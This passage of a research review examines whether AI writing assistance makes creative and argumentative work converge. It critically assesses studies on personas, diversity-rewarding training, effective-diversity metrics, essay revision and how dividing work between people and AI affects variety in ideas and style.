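There is little direct evidence on whether changing the model restores variety. The closest test, in *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), compared personalized, partly personalized and generic assistants when people wrote campaigns. On a score where lower values meant more uniform content, AI-only campaigns averaged 31.8. People's finished campaigns averaged 53.7 with the generic assistant, 56.5 with the partly personalized one and 52.3 with the personalized one. The paper argues from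 indirect evidence that personalization counters convergence, but these averages show no clear benefit.

A model given samples of someone's writing might imitate their prose perfectly without making their ideas more distinctive, so a study of this method should measure style and content separately.

### Training that rewards variety

If post-training reduces variety, developers could change what it rewards. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes several ways to do this:

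- DivPO selects training answers that are good but rare.
- CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.
- Spectrum Tuning trains the model on many different valid answers to the same request.

Training a model to have a better default would help people who never change a setting, which is its main advantage over the other remedies. But only people who can retrain the model can do this, whereas anyone can reword a request. Companies could reword requests automatically, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, and this would also help people who never change a setting.

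Collecting more ratings probably won't solve the problem by itself. If most raters prefer typical answers, a larger set of ratings only measures that preference more precisely. The most varied model isn't always the best either, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can also be too varied. These findings concern the models' own output. To test the effect on writers' finished work, researchers would randomly assign them to the original or retrained model.

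### Counting only works of adequate quality

A model that produced random words would score well on most measures of variety. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore propose measuring effective diversity, which counts only differences between outputs of adequate quality. The simplest version is:

effective diversity = number of different outputs that are good enough / total number of outputs

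Suppose a base model writes ten stories with ten different plots, but only three make sense. Its effective diversity is 0.3. A post-trained model also writes ten stories. Nine make sense, and those nine share five different plots, so its effective diversity is 0.5.

Creative writing has no clear pass mark, so Shypula and colleagues use a gradual version. They score each pair of stories and average the results:

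score for a pair = quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

Two poor but very different stories, with qualities of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.2, score 0.4 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.128. Two good but fairly similar stories, with qualities of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6, score 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.324.

The researchers generated stories from 100 prompts with Llama models at different stages of training. Compared with the base models, preference training greatly reduced ordinary diversity, but it raised effective diversity by 1.53 standard deviations and made vocabulary more varied. In a separate test on programming, preference training made the working programs more alike, but the models wrote so many more of them that effective diversity still rose.

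This is a good reason not to treat every loss of raw variety in AI-only output as harmful. But the score for stories depends heavily on quality. Quality enters the formula twice, so doubling the quality of both stories in a pair quadruples the pair's score even if they remain just as similar. The researchers also used an AI model to judge quality, and it might prefer conventional stories.

Effective diversity is less suitable for judging suggestions that a person will rework. A badly written story with an original premise adds little to the score, even though a writer might be able to use the premise. For assisted work, it makes more sense to apply the measure to what people finally submit.

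### AI revisions of student essays

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, tested whether the wording of a request affects how much AI revision makes human writing converge. They had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US Electoral College, using three different prompts for each essay. The first only asked it to improve the essay. The second, a structural prompt, asked for stronger arguments, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs. The third asked it to rewrite the essay "in your own way".

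Another model, GPT-5, scored each essay on five features. The table shows how the variance of the scores changed:

| Feature | Improve | Structural | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

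Cohesion converged whichever prompt the researchers used. With the simplest prompt, the average score of the least cohesive third of essays rose from 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5, while that of the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. Much of this convergence is probably an improvement, since few readers want essays with poorly linked paragraphs.

Inoshita and colleagues give most attention to depth of argument, where the structural prompt increased variance. They conclude that convergence depends on how people use AI and is not inherent to the technology. The result supports this less strongly than it seems to. After revision with the structural prompt, depth averaged 3.36 with a standard deviation of 0.37, nearly the same as for essays GPT-5-mini wrote alone, which averaged 3.37 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The increase in variance could therefore reflect the AI's own variation rather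 than differences between students that remained after revision.

As in Sourati and colleagues' rewriting experiment, no writer used the AI or decided what to keep. Every essay in a group also received the same prompt, so the study can't show what would happen if each student wrote their own prompt.

### Giving different writers different ideas

Wan and Kalman tested how varied AI suggestions affect finished human work. They created ten personas with different cultural backgrounds, interests and ways of thinking, then had GPT-4o write 30 three-sentence plots as each persona, all about an adventure on another planet. On a scale where 100 means identical, the average similarity was 87.41 between plots by the same persona and 82.93 between plots by different personas. The most distinctive persona was Carlos, who is from the Caribbean and loves comedy and technology.

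For comparison, the researchers ran Doshi and Hauser's original prompt 30 times and got an average of 90.99. The personas may not explain the whole difference, because the original prompt went to an older model, GPT-4, and produced one plot at a time, while each persona's plots came from a request for 31 at once. Asking for a list can increase variety by itself, so comparing plots by the same persona with plots by different personas gives better evidence of what the personas contributed.

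People then wrote stories with or without access to these plots. Stories by people who had the plots were as varied as those by people without AI, and there was some evidence that they were more varied when each writer had only one plot. This is the most direct evidence that changing an assistant's suggestions can prevent convergence in finished work. Like Doshi and Hauser's experiment, it mainly concerns content. A comparison group drawn from the same writers and given ordinary AI plots would show more precisely how much the personas helped.

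The mixtures of models and personas that Nguyen and colleagues tested also helped preserve variety in finished work. In both studies, the researchers arranged the variety in advance, so users didn't have to think of a persona or write a better prompt. An AI company could do the same by assigning each user a persona at random. With ten personas like Wan and Kalman's, two users would have a one-in-ten chance of sharing one, and the average similarity between their plots would be about 83.4, regardless of the number of users. But with a million users, about 100,000 people would be getting ideas from each persona.

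## Testing whether a different division of work restores variety

A person can also keep the same assistant and change which parts of the work it does. AI can help with a story's idea, outline, draft or editing. If convergence comes mainly from shared ideas, people could avoid most of it by planning their own stories, but if it also comes from shared prose, they would have to write more of the sentences themselves.

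### Planning a story or approving one

Hosanagar and Ahn asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story without AI, then another on a second day with ChatGPT 3.5. They randomly gave each student one of three designs for the second story:

- ChatGPT came up with the idea, outlined the story, wrote it and edited it. The student could accept or reject its work but had instructions not to add ideas.
- The student thought of the idea and outlined the story alone. ChatGPT then wrote and edited it, and the student accepted or rejected the result.
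- The student and ChatGPT worked together from the idea to the final edit.

The table gives the average centroid similarity of the stories. For the last column, an AI model labeled each story with one or more of nine genres, and the researchers compared the labels instead of the text.

| How students wrote | Similarity of stories | Similarity of genres |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| Student planned, AI drafted | 0.710 | 0.533 |
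| Both worked throughout | 0.743 | 0.527 |
| AI led | 0.779 | 0.592 |

The gap of 0.069 between the student-planned stories and the AI-led ones is good evidence that the division of work matters, because students were randomly assigned to the two designs. The comparison with unassisted stories is weaker because every student wrote those first, so ChatGPT may not have caused all of the rise from 0.647 to 0.710.

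Genre similarity between stories rose only when AI led. Each AI-led story combined more genres, an average of 4.07 compared with 3.45 for unassisted stories. Someone who read only one AI-led story might have thought it unusually rich, even though the AI-led collection was the least varied of the four.

The AI-led design is an extreme case. The students had so little influence that their stories were close to AI-only output, and people who care about a story probably wouldn't work this way. The comparison between planning alone and working with the AI throughout is more realistic, and it still favored planning alone.

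Planning their own stories seems to have had little downside for the students. Total writing time did not differ significantly between the three designs. Raters scored overall quality from 1 to 7, and the change in score from the first story to the second was 0.43 points worse when AI led than when the student and AI both worked throughout (p = 0.007). It was also 0.27 points worse when AI led than when students planned, though the second difference was not quite significant (p = 0.079).

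### One human step in a chain of AI steps

Li and colleagues divided the work more finely, into six steps per story: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a separate run of GPT-4 Turbo carried out each step, using the output of the step before. In four versions of the experiment, people filled one role and AI did the rest.

The researchers measured variety as 1 minus the average similarity between stories from the same prompt. It averaged 0.53 when people did every step and 0.19 when AI did. With people in one role, the final stories scored as follows:

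| Human role | Variety of final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.214 |
| Drafting | 0.278 |
| Planning | 0.358 |
| Revising | 0.401 |

Reviewers made almost no difference to variety, because the AI rarely acted on their advice. Drafting helped at first, and drafts that people wrote from AI plans were about as varied as drafts that AI wrote from human plans. But two rounds of AI revision reduced the variety of the human drafts by 0.076, compared with 0.04 for the stories that people had planned. Li and colleagues suggest that the AI kept most of the events in a human plan while changing the wording.

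AI and human revisers also tended to make different kinds of changes. In one all-human chain, a reviser replaced an ending in which a woman apparently fell from a cliff with one in which another character caught her. In an all-AI chain, a revision changed "rendering her unseen" to "shielding her from the eyes" without changing the plot. An AI model classified the changes throughout these chains and labeled about 44 percent of those in the all-AI stories as paraphrases.

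Revising did slightly better than planning, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.06). The comparison also isn't quite fair, because people revised each story twice and only one person planned it. Planning may therefore be the better use of limited human time.

The effect of role on quality is less clear. Li and colleagues conclude that human planning kept stories as creative as the AI's own, while human revision made them less creative. Average creativity ratings ranged from 4.54 out of 7 for revising to 5.33 for reviewing, but none of the differences between the four roles was significant. With only about 24 stories per role, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss from planning, and the apparent loss from revising could be due to chance.

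The researchers also calculated which role would be best for people who value variety and creativity to different degrees. Reviewing was best if variety counted for less than about 20 percent of the total, planning if it counted for 20 to 50 percent, and revising if it counted for more. These cutoffs depend on the same uncertain creativity ratings, so they are only a rough guide.

### AI ideas or AI polish

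Dong and Yakura's metaphor experiment more directly compares ideation, in which AI suggested the metaphors, with refinement, in which it only helped people explain their own. Centroid similarity between the metaphors was 0.037 lower with refinement than with ideation (p < 0.001).

This result is less surprising given that Dong and Yakura instructed the assistant not to offer a metaphor, or even a hint, until the person had written one. The assistant could therefore make the metaphors more alike only by influencing people from one task to the next. A typical chatbot has no such instruction, so people who want to protect their ideas from its influence would have to think of them before opening it.

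When Dong and Yakura included the explanations, refinement lost this advantage and the two AI groups no longer differed significantly (p = 0.12). That might not matter to someone collecting ideas for a product, but it matters for writing because readers see the finished text.

*Timing Matters* (2025) tested the order of work differently. Sixty people gave arguments to support a claim, such as that daytime sleepiness increases the risk of some health conditions. Half could use AI from the start, while the others had to think of arguments alone first. Those who started alone submitted ideas that overlapped less with the AI's suggestions, scoring 0.648 on average compared with 0.899 (p = 0.006).

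Less overlap with AI ideas should make different people's work less alike, but the experiment didn't compare ideas between people. The overlap score also rises with the number of AI ideas a person received, so people who used AI from the start may have scored higher partly because they requested more ideas. The variety within each person's list did not differ significantly between groups.

If using AI for ideas raised ratings much more than using it for refinement, people would have a personal reason to choose the use that reduces variety more. Dong and Yakura argue that this conflict exists. They had 351 people rate the metaphors and explanations from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used AI. Among native English speakers, using AI for ideas raised ratings for novelty and surprise by 4.8 points, and using it for refinement raised them by 2.9. Both uses raised ratings for aptness and explanation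 by about 3 points. Non-native speakers gained significantly only from using AI for ideas, and only in aptness and explanation.

The conflict seems mild, at least in this experiment. In a direct comparison that included both native and non-native speakers, refinement scored only 1.3 points lower than ideation on novelty and surprise, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.178). Many writers could probably keep their own ideas without readers rating their work much lower.

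### Writers who use a second language

Without AI, non-native English speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers, and most of that difference remained when AI refined the metaphors. The gap in centroid similarity was 0.024 without AI and 0.018 with refinement. Dong and Yakura argue that AI ideas, by contrast, can cancel out the variety that people from different language backgrounds bring to a group. The gap was smaller with ideation, but chance could explain that result.

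Non-native English speakers in the AI groups could talk to the assistant in English or their own language. Of the 228 people with this choice, 84 used their own language, and the assistant translated their answers into English. Across the two AI groups, average similarity was 0.442 for native English speakers, 0.427 for non-native speakers who used English and 0.421 for those who used their own language.

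Dong and Yakura recommend that people think in their own language and translate at the end. Someone searching for a metaphor in Polish or Arabic might find comparisons that wouldn't occur to them in English. But the two groups of non-native speakers differed by only 0.006, and people chose which language to use, so those who preferred not to use English may have had different ideas anyway. Randomly assigning the language would show whether the advice works.

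Translating late could also bring back a shared style. If one AI system translates everyone's answers, people from many countries could express different ideas in much the same English. Consistent with this, when Dong and Yakura included the explanations, the answers by people who used their own language were no longer significantly more varied than those by other non-native speakers or by native speakers.

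### Two assistants with different roles

Kumar and colleagues kept people in charge of the writing but varied the AI help they received. Each participant wrote one argumentative and one creative essay, with at least five minutes for each. One group had no AI, a second had either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 as a general assistant, and a third had both models at once.

In the third group, the two models had different jobs. For argumentative essays, one raised counterarguments while the other commented on logic and evidence. For creative essays, one focused on imagination and voice, and the other on structure and craft. The researchers assigned these jobs to the models at random. The models gave comments of up to 50 words as people wrote.

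| Help | Average similarity of main points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.735 |
| One general assistant | 0.748 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 |

Two assistants appear to have prevented most of the convergence, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. Essays in the one-assistant group were significantly more alike than unassisted essays, while those in the two-assistant group were not. However, the direct comparison between the one- and two-assistant groups was not significant (p = 0.065), and the analysis included only 247 people, so the results don't establish that two assistants were better than one.

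The experiment also changed two things at once. Writers with two assistants received advice from a second model, and they received specialized rather than general advice, so either change could have helped. Testing them separately would require one group in which a single model plays both roles and another in which two models both give general advice.

Specialized roles may be the more likely explanation. Some writers with one assistant used GPT-5.2 and others used Claude, but the group's main points still converged. With two specialists, each writer has to decide which advice to follow, so one might add a counterargument while another reorganizes the evidence.

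Both AI groups wrote better essays than the group without AI, according to an AI judge whose scores agreed well with human ratings. The two AI groups' essays did not differ significantly in quality, but people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused. One said that the suggestions made them "less sure about my direction". A writer who finds this annoying may stop using one of the assistants, which would remove any benefit to variety.

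### Whether human planning protects style

None of these experiments measured style separately from content. Kumar and colleagues compared main points, and the other experiments that compared different people's work used general-purpose embeddings. The results are mostly evidence that people can keep their ideas varied by doing more of the thinking themselves.

Hosanagar and Ahn's results do contain a hint about style. When students planned their own stories and ChatGPT wrote them, the full texts were more alike than those of unassisted stories, but the genres were not. Similar prose could explain this. One student who had planned a story complained that the AI's draft "just didn't have my voice." But the stories' genres were compared using nine labels, which leave out most of a plot, so ChatGPT may also have filled different students' outlines with similar scenes and characters.

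The best direct evidence comes from Baumler and colleagues, whose participants supplied the details, such as where a couple had met, for the AI drafts they edited. Editing made the texts 0.69 standard deviations less alike in style, but they remained much more alike than texts people wrote alone. A typical edited text was closer in style to other people's edited texts than to its own author's unassisted writing.

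The participants made many personal changes. Some switched to British spelling, one replaced "cozy" with "comfortable", and another cut a flowery description of someone's generosity down to "an amazing man". These changes made the texts more individual, but they kept enough of the AI's prose that the texts remained alike.

Their plans could be as short as 30 characters, and a detailed outline might have led to more distinctive drafts. But even a long outline contains few finished sentences and usually leaves rhythm, grammar and tone to whoever writes the draft, so there is little reason to expect planning to preserve variety in those features unless the planner also gives instructions about style.

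In Jo and Raghavan's story experiment, all participants had up to five minutes to plan without AI, and then some got an AI assistant for the writing. Of those with an assistant, 91 percent asked it for at least one complete draft. Planning without AI did not prevent the finished stories from converging. It might have reduced the convergence, but the experiment had no group that planned with AI for comparison.

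People could instead write the whole draft and use AI only to edit it. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) offer some reason to think this would preserve more of a writer's style. They had three language models edit 1,000 human texts in many ways, then compared 273,420 edited versions with texts that AI wrote from scratch.

The vocabulary of the AI-written texts was about two standard deviations more varied than that of human texts, and word use was spread more evenly across it. Editing increased the variety only slightly and made the spread less even. Its clearest effect was on lexical density, the share of words that carry most of the meaning, such as nouns and verbs. A program that used 14 simple features of style distinguished edited texts from AI-written ones fairly well, but was much less accurate at distinguishing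 them from human ones.

These results measure how far AI moves a typical text, not how much variety it removes. Sourati and colleagues' rewriting experiment measured variety, and even requests to improve grammar usually reduced it. Authors didn't review the edits in either study, so a careful writer who accepts only a few corrections would probably lose less.

An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning a person or an AI to plan each story and, separately, a person or an AI to draft it. Researchers would then compare the four groups using function words and a style embedding tested on texts about the same topic. If human plans preserve stylistic variety, AI drafts based on them should differ more from one another in style than AI drafts based on AI plans. Hosanagar and Ahn have published their data, so researchers could begin by comparing function words in stories from their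 three designs.
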